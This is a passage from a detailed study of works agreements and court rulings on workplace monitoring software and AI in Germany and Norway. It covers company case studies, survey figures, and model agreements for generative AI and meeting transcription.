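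In *8 AZR 225/23* (2024), the Bundesarbeitsgericht left in place a larger award of €1,500 to an employee who had been watched on his employer's behalf by private detectives, who noted details of his visible state of health. Neither amount would discourage a large company. If 1,000 employees each won €200, the company would owe €200,000, but each of them would have to sue and prove damage.

The €200 compensation was for an infringement of the GDPR, not for breaking the agreement, which served as evidence of what the company had needed. The claim covered only the later processing in Workday, because the copying took place before the two sides signed the list and before the GDPR applied. During the Workday trial, the works council could have asked a court to order the company to keep to the annex. That would probably have helped the other employees more than the chair's own claim, since it could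 have ended the processing of everyone's extra data.

### A refuse truck in Norway

In 2013 Norway's Supreme Court ruled on purpose binding in a case where no works council had a veto. The waste company Avfallsservice had GPS equipment in its trucks to help run its collection rounds, and it compared the GPS records with a driver's timesheets to check his working hours. The court held that the comparison was unlawful. Under the Personal Data Act then in force, an employer could not reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one without the employee's consent, which the driver had not given. The court did not award him compensation.

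The Norwegian judges accepted the stated purpose of the GPS system and treated a check on working hours as something different. The German judges in the foundry case described the camera's purpose so broadly that a dismissal fitted within it. The comparison is not exact, because the Norwegian court had to decide whether the employer had acted lawfully, and the German court whether it could use the evidence. But the purpose of the GPS system was narrower and easier to prove than that of the gate camera, which helps explain the results. A judge can compare a new use with a written purpose such as "planning collection rounds".

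The Supreme Court applied a statute, so a driver in a company without a union could have relied on the same rule. A union could have raised the issue earlier under the technology agreement, which requires discussions before an employer uses a system for a new purpose. If the company had held those discussions and gone ahead anyway, the statute would still have prohibited the new use. Norwegian courts may also exclude improperly obtained evidence, but only in special cases, so employees there cannot count on this remedy either.

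### Which remedy went with which clause

| Clause | Case | Result for the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation ban | Foundry, 2023 | Court may use the badge records despite the ban |
| Deletion period | Foundry, 2023 | Court may use a recording that the employer probably kept for many months |
| Closed list of data | Workday, 2025 | €200, under the GDPR |
| Purpose binding, by statute | Avfallsservice, 2013 | Use declared unlawful, no compensation |
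| None, only the employee's personality right | Keylogger, 2017 | Court disregards the data, dismissal fails |

The employee in the keylogger case got the best result, without the help of a works agreement. The closed list was the most effective clause because it was precise enough for a judge to compare with what the company had sent. The evaluation ban was the least effective, but it was also tested under the least favourable conditions, in a dispute over alleged pay fraud. A works council that sued over forbidden performance rankings before anyone lost a job would have a much stronger case than the foundry workers had.

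Court rulings give a distorted picture of how often employers break agreements and what happens when they do. Employees usually sue when they lose their jobs, so many of the cases concern dismissals. Few people go to court over a poor appraisal or a missed promotion, even if forbidden data caused it. Many disputes end in a settlement, and the threat of an injunction may be enough to make an employer switch off a report. In both situations the agreement can succeed without a ruling. The published cases therefore cannot show whether a clause that failed in court usually works in practice.

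Other breaches stay hidden because employees do not know what data the employer has or who has looked at it. The team spokesman learned about the recordings because the employer used them against him. In the Workday case, the claimant chaired the works council, knew from the agreement which data to expect and kept asking until the company told him what it had stored. An employee who had never seen the annex would have had no reason to suspect that the company had stored data not listed there.

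## Company studies and surveys on how agreements work in practice

Most software agreements never come before a judge, so researchers have to ask the people who use them how the agreements work. So far, researchers have mostly asked works council members and union representatives, who know the agreements well. But many of them also negotiated the agreements and have reason to view them favorably.

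### IBM: a risk scale without a hard case

In 2019 IBM wanted to introduce an AI system that would advise managers worldwide on how much to raise their employees' pay. The company's German group works council, which represents employees across the group's companies, negotiated a pilot agreement. During the talks it realised that many more AI systems would follow and that an agreement on this one would not be enough. *KI verstehen, bewerten und begrenzen* (Seibold and Grasy, 2022) describes the framework agreement that followed. The union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation published this portrait, which relies on works council members and union officials.

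Under the agreement, IBM must answer a fixed list of questions about each AI system, and the group works council uses the answers to place the system in one of five risk categories. The council reviews systems in the lowest two categories and enters them in a list on the intranet. Medium-risk and high-risk systems each need their own detailed rules. IBM may not introduce systems in the top category, such as those that decide on personnel measures for individual employees. Management resisted this category for a long time because it amounts to a ban.

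The agreement does not define AI. The two sides decide together whether a system counts as AI, and the works council's chair told Seibold and Grasy that the council's vote settles any doubt. This avoids a long argument about definitions. Employees can also check the intranet list and ask questions if a system they use is missing from it.

By November 2022, however, IBM had not introduced any higher-risk AI in Germany, so the stricter rules had never been used. An AI ethics council, with members from management and the works council, had discussed cases only in theory. The portrait shows that a large employer was willing to sign a ban, but not whether the ban would last if management badly wanted a forbidden system.

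IBM also had an unusual motive to sign, because it sells AI and wanted to show German customers how to introduce its products with a works council's consent. The works council had three software developers in its negotiating group, so it did not need an outside expert. Few workplaces have an employer with such a motive or a works council with such expertise.

A further rule, that a human must make the final decision, is hard to put into practice. A manager who accepts every pay suggestion without thinking has still formally made each decision. Seibold and Grasy note that explaining the suggestions can help managers but cannot make the decision for them. A simple check is to count how often managers depart from the suggestions. If they almost never do, the works council could ask why.

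### Deutsche Telekom: negotiating only the exceptions

Deutsche Telekom, the former state telephone company, has more than 90,000 employees in Germany, and nearly 80 per cent of its workforce belongs to a union. *Human-centered AI through employee participation* (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024) is based on the company's agreements, interviews with members of its group works council, and observation of the council's work over two years. Telekom was a partner in a related research project funded by the Federal Labour Ministry. Three of the four researchers work at a joint office of Ruhr University Bochum and the metalworkers' union IG Metall.

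Telekom and its group works council signed an agreement on AI, the "AI Manifesto", in October 2022. It builds on a general agreement covering all IT systems. For each new system, the two sides follow the same steps:

1. Management informs the group works council as early as possible.
2. The two sides draw up a profile of the system, which they manage in project software.
3. The works council checks the profile against the general rules and rates the system's potential for harm on a five-level scale.
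4. If the system fits the general rules, the council closes the profile and nobody negotiates. If it does not, the two sides negotiate only the points where it departs from them.

The top level covers AI that could monitor employees' behaviour or performance in ways that affect their pay. The works council rejects such systems but may partly agree if an evaluation shows that the company can rule out these functions.

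The works council can also demand an extra check of a running system, but only if it notices signs that someone is using the system in breach of the agreement.

Council members told the researchers that they had rarely needed their veto, and often only because of a misunderstanding. This could mean that the general rules settle most conflicts in advance, or that the council rates systems too leniently. To find out which, someone would have to rate a sample of the closed profiles again without knowing the original result. Haipeter and colleagues leave the question open. They write that the rules were still in a learning phase a year after the signing and that researchers need to study how the rules work in practice.

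### Siemens: a questionnaire without an agreement

A dispute at Siemens began with software that assessed applicants for apprenticeships. The central works council suspected that it used AI. Management denied this, but later admitted that nobody had looked closely and that it had been glad to rely on the manufacturer's word. Grasy, Seibold and Klengel (2024) include the case among four company portraits in *KI und algorithmische Systeme verstehen, bewerten und begrenzen*, written for the Hans Böckler Foundation. They interviewed works council members, the councils' staff and union officials, and read agreements and internal documents. Grasy also advises works councils on IT and AI systems.

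Siemens used to buy software first. The data protection officer then examined it, and the works council regulated it with a checklist. By that stage nobody could change the software's basic functions or its purpose in the company. The AI card, a questionnaire that the head of the company's AI laboratory had started, is meant to bring the works council in earlier. It has fourteen headings and asks, for example:

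- which data the software can access, and whether they come from employees or customers
- whether people can correct its automatic decisions, and how
- what the software should not be used for
- whether it is a demonstration, a pilot or a full roll-out

The question about unsuitable uses is especially helpful, since it makes the people introducing the system write down limits before anyone has a reason to stretch them. But the works council could not ask a court to enforce the limits on a card as it could with a works agreement, because a card is only a description and Siemens still had no general agreement on AI in 2023. Haipeter and colleagues add that the council was still mostly reacting to AI after its introduction. It had more success with the company's data lake, where an agreement sets minimum standards for any application that uses the data and gives the council a complete annual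 list of them.

According to *Künstliche Intelligenz, die Herausforderungen sind jetzt!*, a talk by a member of the central works council (Kuttner, 2026), the card had become part of the standard procedure for introducing data-processing systems by February 2026. One committee examines monitoring and reports on individuals, and another examines the effects on jobs. Agreeing on a framework for AI was still one of the council's priorities.

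By then, Siemens had several hundred funded applications based on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. With that many, even a good questionnaire can become a formality. The works council is developing a partly automated tool to assess AI applications, and Kuttner's slides include an instruction for an AI system to find the points in a file that need the council's attention. This is a sensible way to sort hundreds of files, as long as a person still reads some of the ones the system classifies as harmless.

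### DuPont: checking who ran which report

The chemical company DuPont has gone furthest in checking compliance, according to Grasy and colleagues. Its German subsidiary, with about 2,000 employees, introduced Workday, the cloud personnel system that also featured in the €200 compensation case. The agreement rules out AI in several parts of the system, so Workday may not make automated decisions or suggestions in personnel administration, filter job applications in advance or use AI in reports containing personal data.

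Every three months, the central works council receives a list showing which users have run which reports from the system. If a report looks odd, the council asks the person who ran it what it was for. The chair said that word of this had spread and that managers had become more cautious about running reports. Each local works council also has two log-ins, which it may use only to check whether the company is following the rules.

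This is a real audit, though the works council runs it itself, and Grasy and colleagues give no figures on how many reports it questioned or how many broke the rules. The agreement does not technically block forbidden combinations of data fields, so a manager can still run an improper report and explain it afterwards. The list also cannot show what a manager did with a proper report. Still, the review has an advantage over waiting for complaints, because the council can question a report even if the employees in it never learn it exists.

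The works council also has to approve updates. DuPont must present each one six weeks in advance, and the council can have it stopped if the two sides disagree. This gives the council more control than the MyHR agreement, which lets the employer keep using a changed system during talks. It also makes more work for the council, which has to understand every update within six weeks.

### Norway: agreements in banks, little in newsrooms

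For the Norwegian study of finance and news media, Kuldova and Rudningen held fifteen individual interviews and two focus groups with eleven participants in 2023 and 2024. Three unions suggested possible participants, and the European Parliament gave the study financial support. Several people declined because they had no time, particularly those in jobs with strict performance targets, who may have had the most to say about monitoring.

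The finance sector's basic agreement requires a company-level agreement on any use of workload statistics. One such agreement requires a separate agreement for each measurement system, covering its purpose, the data recorded, who has access and how long the company keeps the data. A joint committee must discuss every year whether the measurements are still needed. Union representatives must have an overview of all the agreements in force, which gives them a register of measurement systems.

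These clauses regulate managers' evaluation of individuals but do not ban it. Another company's agreement expressly lets an employee's immediate manager use individual figures for follow-up and performance reviews. In customer service at one bank, managers discussed results mainly by team, as the agreements intended, but individual figures still played a part in pay talks, and employees also used them to argue for a rise.

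Union representatives reported some clear successes. They had stopped the use of screens showing the best and worst performers, and one bank dropped a system from its foreign head office that made staff log out to go to the toilet. The company agreements gave the representatives a specific text to cite.

Employee representatives found breaches largely by chance. At one bank, a manager warned staff to be careful what they wrote in Microsoft Teams because someone was watching. The union investigated and found that the bank was recording everything in Teams. The bank is legally required to record certain conversations with customers and could not separate these from the rest. Under an interim agreement, it still records everything, but nobody uses the recordings. This relies entirely on people not looking at them, and without a record of who opens the files, the union would probably need another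 careless remark to discover a breach.

The agreements largely left out security software. Representatives tended to see it as a technical matter for the IT department, although it can collect more information about an employee than sales statistics do. Newsroom unions paid little attention to algorithmic systems. Managers usually involved union representatives and staff only after choosing a new system, even though the basic agreement requires earlier notice. One journalist described being told about the change, given the reasons and then trained. The text of the agreement was much the same as elsewhere, so the difference from the banks probably comes largely from the finance union's habit of negotiating about measurement.

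### What a larger survey found

Case studies cannot show how common these practices are. The best recent figures for Germany come from *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026). Both researchers work at the Weizenbaum Institute, which is funded by the federal research ministry and the state of Berlin. A survey centre telephoned managers at 385 workplaces in 2024 and 440 in 2025, all with at least 50 employees and a works council. It also interviewed a works council member at 224 workplaces in 2024 and 233 in 2025. The workplaces were sampled randomly within quotas for size and industry, which favoured larger workplaces and industries likely to use AI.

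The share of workplaces with at least one AI application in regular use rose from 50 to 62 per cent. The number with a works agreement specifically on AI rose from four to 31, still only 7 per cent of the workplaces surveyed, or 13 per cent of those where a works council member gave an interview. Many of the others may regulate AI through their general IT agreements, which also became more common.

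Part of the increase in AI use may come from the change in sample. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of workplaces using or testing AI in personnel work rose from 18 to 25 per cent in the full samples, but only from 16 to 17 per cent among the 160 workplaces that took part in both years. The change in sample may also affect the figures on the number of agreements.

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found that management in cooperative workplaces regularly involves the works council when it introduces technology. In other workplaces it does not, and the two sides argue about how long pilots may last, whether to bring in outside experts, how far the employer may monitor performance and how it handles data. The length of pilots matters because a company can come to depend on a system it still officially calls a test. By 2025, works councils knew more about AI and had better access to training, but the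 divide between the two kinds of workplace remained.

Most managers and works council members expected no change in monitoring from AI, but works council members were somewhat more likely to say that it makes individual performance more visible. The survey recorded opinions, so it cannot show who is right. A manager may not regard a new usage report as monitoring until someone uses it to judge an employee.

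### Does consent slow software down?

Employers complain that getting consent takes months and that agreements end up describing products that have since changed. Unions reply that employees accept new technology more readily when their representatives have helped to set the rules. There are some figures on the first claim, nearly all of them from works councils themselves:

| Company | What the two sides negotiated | Time |
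|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg Materials | Complex systems such as Microsoft 365 | At least 12 months at first, later 6 to 8 |
| Heidelberg Materials | Simpler systems | 3 months |
| Heidelberg Materials | New agreement on communication systems | 3 years, still unfinished in 2023 |
| DuPont | Workday, including the limits on AI | About 18 months of conflict |

These figures, from Grasy and colleagues, support the employers' basic point. Even at Heidelberg Materials, a building materials company where both sides describe good relations, according to the council, a large system takes half a year. But the figures are estimates from memory, with no start and end dates for individual systems. They also do not show how much time consent added, because a company spends part of those months configuring the software, training staff and checking data protection, which it would have to do anyway.

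Heidelberg Materials sped up its software agreements without weakening the works council's veto. The company now shows its group works council the competing products before choosing one, so the council can object to a function while the company can still buy something else. For urgent systems, the council sometimes lets the company start before the talks are over, on condition that it removes the system if the talks fail. Management prefers to avoid a removal, so it remains open to changes. The condition works only if the company could actually remove the system, which becomes less realistic the longer people use it.

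The employers' second complaint, about outdated agreements, is a good argument against writing a separate agreement for every product. The works councils at IBM and Telekom reached the same conclusion. Their frameworks put the lasting rules in one text and the details of each system in a profile, so the parties need not renegotiate the whole agreement for each new software version. But a framework takes time at the start. IBM's talks on AI began in 2019, and Haipeter and colleagues date the agreement to 2020.

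The evidence for the unions' claim is weaker. In the Weizenbaum survey, both managers and works councils reported that employees accepted AI more readily in 2025 than in 2024, but Krzywdzinski and Wotschack think employees' growing personal experience with AI may explain this. The survey cannot show whether works councils speed up or slow down adoption, because every workplace in it had one.

Kuldova and Rudningen provide a better, though very small, comparison of two Norwegian companies that introduced the same program, Winningtemp, which sends employees short questions about their mood every two weeks. At a publishing house, the union representative heard about it two weeks beforehand and could not get the questions changed. Employees there mostly clicked the happy face to avoid trouble, which made the answers useless to management. At a financial company, the representative sat in the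 group that introduced the program and had some questions removed, added or reworded. Kuldova and Rudningen do not report whether employees there answered more honestly, so the case is stronger evidence that excluding representatives can ruin a system than that involving them improves it.

Other German research suggests that most works councils neither block technology nor do much to shape it. Haipeter and colleagues review several studies and find that councils mostly react to management's plans and try to limit the harm, especially in smaller companies where they lack time and expertise. In logistics and manufacturing, for example, councils negotiated limits on performance monitoring through wearable devices and accepted the efficiency gains in return. This makes widespread blocking seem unlikely, though a few very slow cases could still be expensive for the companies involved.

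A delay of a few months may also keep a company from buying a system that it would later have dropped. In the 2025 Weizenbaum survey, 40 workplaces reported giving up an AI application in IT after a pilot, and 21 reported giving one up in personnel work. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that expectations had often been too high.

### The 2026 reform plans

The dispute over delay is now about legislation. In July 2026 the German government set out a plan to speed up the introduction of software, and employers made their own proposals in September. A joint paper on AI in December left co-determination unresolved, so the works council's veto over monitoring software remains the central point of disagreement.

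The company studies help in judging reforms that would treat a works council's silence after a few weeks as consent. At DuPont, the works council won its limits on AI because management was in a hurry. The council's chair said the company had previously called some of these concessions impossible. Under such a reform, management could wait instead of making an offer. Works councils with few resources would suffer most, since they need the longest to understand a system.

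Other changes would save time without removing that pressure. IBM's general IT agreement already names the chair of the conciliation committee, so the two sides cannot lose weeks arguing over who should lead it. The law could also set a deadline for the committee's decision that starts running only when the employer has supplied a complete profile of the system, which would give employers a reason to prepare their documents early. A deadline for the works council would not have helped at Siemens, where much of the delay came from a personnel department that could not say whether its own software used AI.

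### Why cooperative companies are over-represented

The companies in these portraits are far from typical. Grasy and colleagues write that all four works councils they portray had become strong enough to win their employers' acceptance. An employer in a bitter dispute is less likely to open its documents to researchers, and a works council that failed has less reason to volunteer. Even with help, agreements are not the usual result. Nearly 100 companies took part in a union project that gave works councils outside consultants and up to ten workshops each, and they signed around 20 agreements, according to Haipeter and colleagues.

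Fewer than one in ten eligible private workplaces in Germany have a works council. Large workplaces are much more likely to have one, so works councils represent a far larger share of employees, though still a minority. None of the German studies covers workplaces without a works council.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits of IBM, Siemens, DuPont and Heidelberg Materials | How a clause becomes a routine, and why the council wanted it | How managers see it, or how often they break it |
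| Telekom study | How a works council sorts many systems over time | Whether it sorted them correctly |
| Norwegian interviews | Breaches and workarounds that no agreement mentions | How common they are |
| Weizenbaum survey | How many larger workplaces with works councils have AI agreements | Whether anyone follows them, or what happens without a works council |

All of these studies relied on interviews, surveys and documents, and none included an inspection of the software. A researcher could check compliance without much difficulty by picking twenty systems at random from a company's register, asking an administrator to open the settings in front of the works council, and comparing the reports, access rights and deletion periods with the agreement. Repeating this at companies with poor labour relations, as well as at those that volunteer, would show much more about which clauses companies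 follow than another case study of a successful negotiation.

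## Agreements on generative AI since 2023

Most works councils do not have software developers among their negotiators, as IBM's does, or Telekom's long experience with IT agreements. They can start from the guidance that unions, employers and data protection specialists now publish. A model text is weaker evidence than a signed agreement, because it shows what its drafters think fair or achievable and no employer has had to accept it.

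The fullest text is *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (Ranft and Wannöffel, 2026), a complete draft agreement with a commentary on each clause. It comes from the joint office of Ruhr University Bochum and IG Metall, which also took part in the Telekom study. In IG Metall's own guide for works councils, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Grasy proposes wording for a framework agreement but warns readers not to copy it unchecked. On the employers' side, Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues wrote *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* for Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry. It sets out what a company should negotiate but does not include a full draft agreement. *KI-gestützte Transkription von Videokonferenzen* (2026), from the German data protection association GDD, contains a model agreement for a single use, the automatic transcription of video meetings. Its drafters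 include data protection staff from Evonik and BP's European company.

Signed agreements are harder to examine. The machine maker Eickhoff signed one in December 2025 and the truck maker MAN in 2026. Eickhoff's management and works council tried out the Bochum draft with its authors, who then developed it further. Ranft and Wannöffel report that their company projects so far have led to framework agreements based on the draft. They publish only the general wording, with blanks for the company's name and the area of use, so readers cannot tell which clauses Eickhoff's management accepted, softened or refused.

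### What the drafters took from older IT agreements

Under the Bochum draft, the employer may not use data from AI systems to monitor behaviour or performance, or as grounds for poor appraisals, warnings and similar measures. Managers may set targets for a process, but the figures must not refer to individuals, and missing a target must not lead to action against anyone. Any personnel measure based on information obtained in breach of the agreement has no effect, and the employer must reverse it. The 2013 SharePoint agreement had much the same remedy.

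The draft also has a closed list of purposes. The employer may collect and evaluate personal data only for:

- system security
- data protection and data security
- checking compliance with works agreements and the law
- finding and correcting technical errors, in order to control and optimise the systems
- meeting legal duties to keep records
- meeting the requirements of tax authorities and auditors

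These purposes suit the log files of a conventional program but not an assistant that people use for their daily work, because much of what it handles contains personal data. An employee who asks it to summarise a colleague's email is processing the colleague's data for none of the six purposes. Read literally, the list forbids an ordinary use of the software that the agreement is meant to allow. The draft leaves the purpose of each category of data to an annex, where the two sides could name the actual work, but it doesn't settle whether the annex can add to the list. The evaluation ban adds to the problem by allowing the data to be used only for planning the AI application and controlling its time and cost, which is not on the list either.

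Grasy lists the tools that works councils have used until now: agreed lists of data, access roles, limits on connections between systems, and a general ban on anything the agreement does not permit. The guide treats these as still important but often no longer sufficient for AI, partly because conventional software returns stored information while an AI system creates new content. This particularly weakens the closed list of reports. A works council can compare the reports in a personnel system with an annex, but an assistant has no fixed set of reports. A manager can type "who on my team took longest to answer customers last month?" and get a ranking that nobody designed. The annex still forbids the ranking but cannot prevent it unless the assistant has no access to the data.

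### Risk classes, trials and human decisions

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems into four levels, from minimal risk to prohibited. Systems that select applicants, assign tasks on the basis of personal behaviour or assess employees' performance count as high-risk. The Bochum draft adopts these four levels. Before buying an AI application, the employer fills in a form on the expected changes, the employees affected, the opportunities and the risks. A commission of two works council members, two employer representatives and the company's data protection officer then examines it. If the commission finds no risk, the process ends. For high-risk systems, the two sides check in particular whether they need a separate agreement.

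The form gives the works council an impact assessment before the company has spent any money. But the EU's risk levels were not designed for monitoring in the workplace. Ranft and Wannöffel's diagram lists ChatGPT among the permitted systems of limited risk. That may be right for an assistant that receives only what its user types, but the same kind of assistant, connected to every mailbox in the company, could reveal a great deal about each employee to a manager. A works council should therefore also ask of every system, as Telekom's does, what the employer could learn from it about individuals.

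Gehrmann and colleagues prefer a traffic-light system. The company may introduce green systems after informing the works council, but needs approval from a special AI committee for yellow ones and from the central works council for red ones. This would shorten the months of waiting that employers complain about. However, the employer provisionally classifies each system in its profile, and the works council has in effect consented to green systems before seeing them. This would be safer for the works council if it had, say, two weeks to move a system to the next stricter class.

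The trial phase is one of the more useful additions. Under the Bochum draft, a trial lasts at most three months, and the two sides can extend it once by up to three more. They must set criteria for success and finish with a joint review. By then, the employer must have told the works council how much labour it expects to save. The limit should prevent some disputes over the length of pilots, but the draft has no rule for what happens if the two sides disagree at the review. A clause requiring the system to be switched off on the last day unless both sides agree to continue would give the employer a reason to hold the review on time.

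The draft requires human review before any fully automated decision with legal effect applies to an employee. EU data protection law already restricts such decisions, and the harder problem is managers who approve everything. Gehrmann and colleagues cite guidance from Germany's data protection authorities that a merely formal human role is not enough, and that time pressure or short staffing must not lead people to adopt results unchecked. The Bochum draft requires the employer to give employees the time and resources they need to understand the system's output. A works council can check that more easily than a manager's state of mind, for example by comparing the number of cases with the hours allotted to them.

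### Jobs, training and mistakes

The union and employer sides differ most on what AI means for employees who keep within the rules:

| Subject | Ranft and Wannöffel | Gehrmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | No compulsory redundancies linked to the introduction of AI | Existing legal rights, such as negotiating a social plan |
| Pay | No lower pay grade because AI changes a job | No specific guarantee |
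| Training | Before use, in paid working time, with regular refreshers | Short webinars are usual, without rigid long-term commitments |
| Damage caused while using AI | Employee liable only for proven intent | The usual rules on employee liability |
| AI output | Employees label it if it leaves the company, informs a decision or stands as a work result of its own | Employees check it and remain responsible for it |

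Another clause in the Bochum draft weakens the job guarantee by accepting that the company may need to cut staff for reasons other than AI to remain competitive. An employer that introduces AI in March and cuts jobs in October can blame falling orders, and the employee would have to show that AI was the cause. The guarantee would be easier to enforce if it ruled out compulsory redundancies in the affected department for a fixed period, whatever the reason.

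The works council also cannot use its veto over monitoring software to obtain such a guarantee, because the guarantee does not concern monitoring. The employer has to agree to it voluntarily. Ranft and Wannöffel point out that voluntary terms do not automatically stay in force after one side ends the agreement, so their draft keeps the whole text in force until a new one replaces it. Gehrmann and colleagues stress that even a general framework agreement on AI is voluntary. A works council may therefore have to offer quick consent to a particular system in exchange for promises about jobs.

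Rules on prompts, the instructions that people type into an AI system, bind employees more than the employer. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest banning trade secrets, personal data and offensive content from prompts. They note that an employer can change such rules alone if they are in a company guideline, but needs the works council's consent if they are in an agreement. They add that AI applications typically store prompts, and that the law has not settled whether an employer may use them to judge performance. They think the employer could promise the works council not to do so. Such a promise is worth putting in writing because a stored prompt can show what an employee did not know.

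### One meeting, from recording to deletion

The transcription model is the most precise of the new texts, so it is the best one to test on a concrete case. Suppose six engineers meet by video in June to discuss a faulty pump. One of them is hard of hearing. Under GDD's model, the meeting goes as follows:

1. The invitation announces the transcription. It must serve accessibility or the complete documentation of technical details that handwritten minutes would probably get wrong. Mere convenience is not enough. This meeting qualifies on both grounds.
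2. Transcription is off by default. When the organiser starts it, everyone sees or hears a signal, and anyone can stop it without giving a reason.
3. The system identifies speakers by their accounts or microphones. It may not create voice profiles or analyse emotions, and if the company cannot disable such functions, it may not use the system.
4. The system deletes the sound recording as soon as the transcript exists.
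5. The transcript counts as a draft. A person must check it before anyone files it or uses it further, and nobody may attribute a statement to an employee on the basis of an unchecked transcript alone.
6. The system deletes the transcript after two weeks, unless someone has moved it to the document management system as the official minutes.

Two of these rules have awkward effects. If one engineer objects, a hard-of-hearing colleague loses the transcript, although accessibility is the first purpose on the list. Live captions that the system never stores would probably satisfy both people. Deleting the audio immediately also leaves nothing to check a disputed sentence against. If an engineer is transcribed as saying that she tested the valve, and she remembers saying the opposite, the group has only its memories to go on. GDD's explanatory section accepts storage for up to about 72 hours with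 tightly restricted and documented access, but the model agreement does not include this option. A short storage period seems better for employees, since they suffer most from a false record.

The model agreement has no rule on the summaries and task lists that the software produces when the organiser clicks a button after a meeting. GDD mentions summaries only as a danger of unauthorised meeting bots, which may send them to participants or outsiders unasked. The purpose clause does not seem to cover summaries either. The transcript already gives the hard-of-hearing engineer access, and a summary cannot count as complete documentation because it leaves things out. The only remaining purpose is convenience, which the model agreement rules out. Yet summaries are probably a main reason why many companies want the software, so a strict works council and an impatient manager would soon disagree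 about whether the agreement allows them.

Copies of the summary are a bigger problem. By the evening, it is in six mailboxes and a project folder. The model agreement requires the employer to prevent uncontrolled exports and bans saving transcripts on private drives, but that ban does not cover mailboxes. The two-week limit applies to "text files" under the heading "Transcripts", so the works council could argue that it includes the summary, and the employer that it does not. The official minutes have no deletion period, and no rule stops someone from filing the whole transcript as minutes. Lena can ask for her contributions to be removed from the transcript, but the agreement does not give her the same right for the summary.

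In November, the head of department asks the company's general AI assistant which tasks Lena has promised and not finished since the summer. The assistant finds the June summary in a mailbox. The model agreement applies only to the named transcription tool, and its evaluation ban covers "transcripts and metadata". The works council would have a good argument that the ban is pointless if it doesn't cover summaries, but it would first have to learn of the search. The model agreement's access log wouldn't reveal it, because the log only shows who opened a transcript.

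The model could cover the whole chain with a few additions:

- A transcript includes every summary, task list, translation or extract made from it, wherever someone stores it.
- Summaries are either switched off or listed as a separate purpose with a reason.
- All these texts have the same deletion date. Official minutes record results only and have a deletion period of their own.
- The general assistant cannot search any of these texts, and the evaluation ban covers answers drawn from them.

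Works agreements do not apply to senior managers, so GDD provides a parallel guideline for them. It adds one purpose for transcripts, which is passing on knowledge to people who were not present. If a senior manager joins the engineers, two lists of purposes apply to the same transcript, and the company should state that the stricter list governs the whole meeting.

### Regulating categories of use or named systems

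A telephone log had a few possible uses, and the employer chose them when it set up the system. With a general assistant, the user chooses the purpose with every prompt. One person can use it in the same hour to translate a supplier's letter, summarise a team's messages and draft an appraisal. A purpose such as "supporting office work" covers all three, so it doesn't restrict any of them. Anyone writing a list of purposes narrow enough to exclude the appraisal has to anticipate the wording of thousands of harmless requests.

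One answer is to regulate categories of use. Translation might be open to everyone, summaries of other people's messages might need conditions, and personnel decisions might be off limits. These rules still apply if the company changes supplier, and they also cover AI functions added to existing programs. The Bochum draft could move in this direction, but it assigns a risk level to each system, so a general assistant would receive a single level for all three tasks.

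Rules based on categories of use are hard to enforce. To find out whether someone asked the AI for an appraisal, the company would have to read prompts, which is the kind of monitoring the agreement is supposed to prevent. Spot checks with the works council present would still involve reading what employees typed.

The other approach is to regulate each named system, as GDD's model agreement does. An agreement can then list the system's functions, data sources and recipients, and an administrator can show the works council the settings. This takes a lot of work at a company like Siemens, which has several hundred AI applications, and an update may change what a product does without changing its name.

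Gehrmann and colleagues want to avoid this work by treating a central platform such as Microsoft 365 as the subject of the agreement. In their view, an AI component added to the platform usually needs no separate consent. Works councils have good reason to resist this approach. The Federal Labour Court's 2022 ruling on Office 365 decided which works council holds the veto but did not decide whether consent to a package covers every function the supplier adds later. Even by Luther's test for updates, an assistant that can search all of a team's messages probably needs fresh consent.

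Most companies will probably end up with a mixture, especially as existing IT agreements increasingly cover AI. In the Weizenbaum survey cited by Ranft and Wannöffel, the share of workplaces with a general IT agreement that also covers AI rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 37 per cent in 2025. Grasy recommends extending the existing framework. Categories of use are useful for deciding how much scrutiny a system needs, but the binding limits should apply to the named system and the data it can open. The company could give everyone an assistant without access to personnel files and performance figures, and let the personnel department use a separate one under its own agreement. The works council can check that arrangement without reading anyone's prompts.

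### Which weaknesses the new texts repair

The Bochum draft forbids the use of data obtained in breach of the agreement as evidence, repeating the mistake shown by the foundry ruling. Gehrmann and colleagues are right that such a clause has no effect. The draft's duties to delete the data and reverse personnel measures based on them are more useful. GDD's model agreement avoids the problem because it bans the use of transcripts to justify employment measures but does not restrict what courts may consider.

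Some purposes in the Bochum draft are also too broad. "Checking compliance with works agreements and the law" could cover a search for employees who cheat on their timesheets, much as the foundry's vague purpose for its cameras left room for a dismissal.

The Bochum draft does not say after how many days data must be deleted and mostly restates the GDPR, but it puts its deletion rule in the clause on monitoring, which is the safer place since the Hesse ruling of 2024. GDD's model sets a fixed period of two weeks and requires the automatic deletion that would have helped the foundry workers, but it places the period in a section on data minimisation. Gehrmann and colleagues read the Hesse ruling as meaning that the works council's veto does not cover deletion periods, so a works council that wants the two-week period should move it next to the evaluation ban.

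GDD follows the EU court's Workday ruling most closely on necessity. It sees a high risk that a court will find AI transcription unnecessary, and tells companies to document why handwritten minutes would not be enough. GDD is less consistent about the legal basis for the processing, which is the agreement itself according to the model text, but the employer's legitimate interests according to the explanatory section. While the German courts have not settled whether such an agreement can be a legal basis, an employer should document its legitimate interests in any case.

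Committees bring a new risk that decisions will be made without a works council resolution. Ranft and Wannöffel's commentary describes the AI commission as a body that can conclude agreements if the works council delegates the power to it. In the draft itself, the commission only gives advice, yet its finding that a system poses no risk ends the process. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that committees can at most make informal arrangements with the employer, which, unlike works agreements, do not apply directly to employees. Since the Federal Labour Court's 2026 ruling on missing resolutions, a works council would be wise to vote on every classification itself, or at least to delegate the decision in writing and keep the minutes.

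## Limiting what an AI agent may do

The older agreements mostly limit what an employer may record and read. An AI agent also enters data, sends messages and moves money. Gehrmann and colleagues name invoice processing as a typical job for office software that combines automation with AI. Invoice processing is a good test case because a wrong setting can cost the company money the same day.

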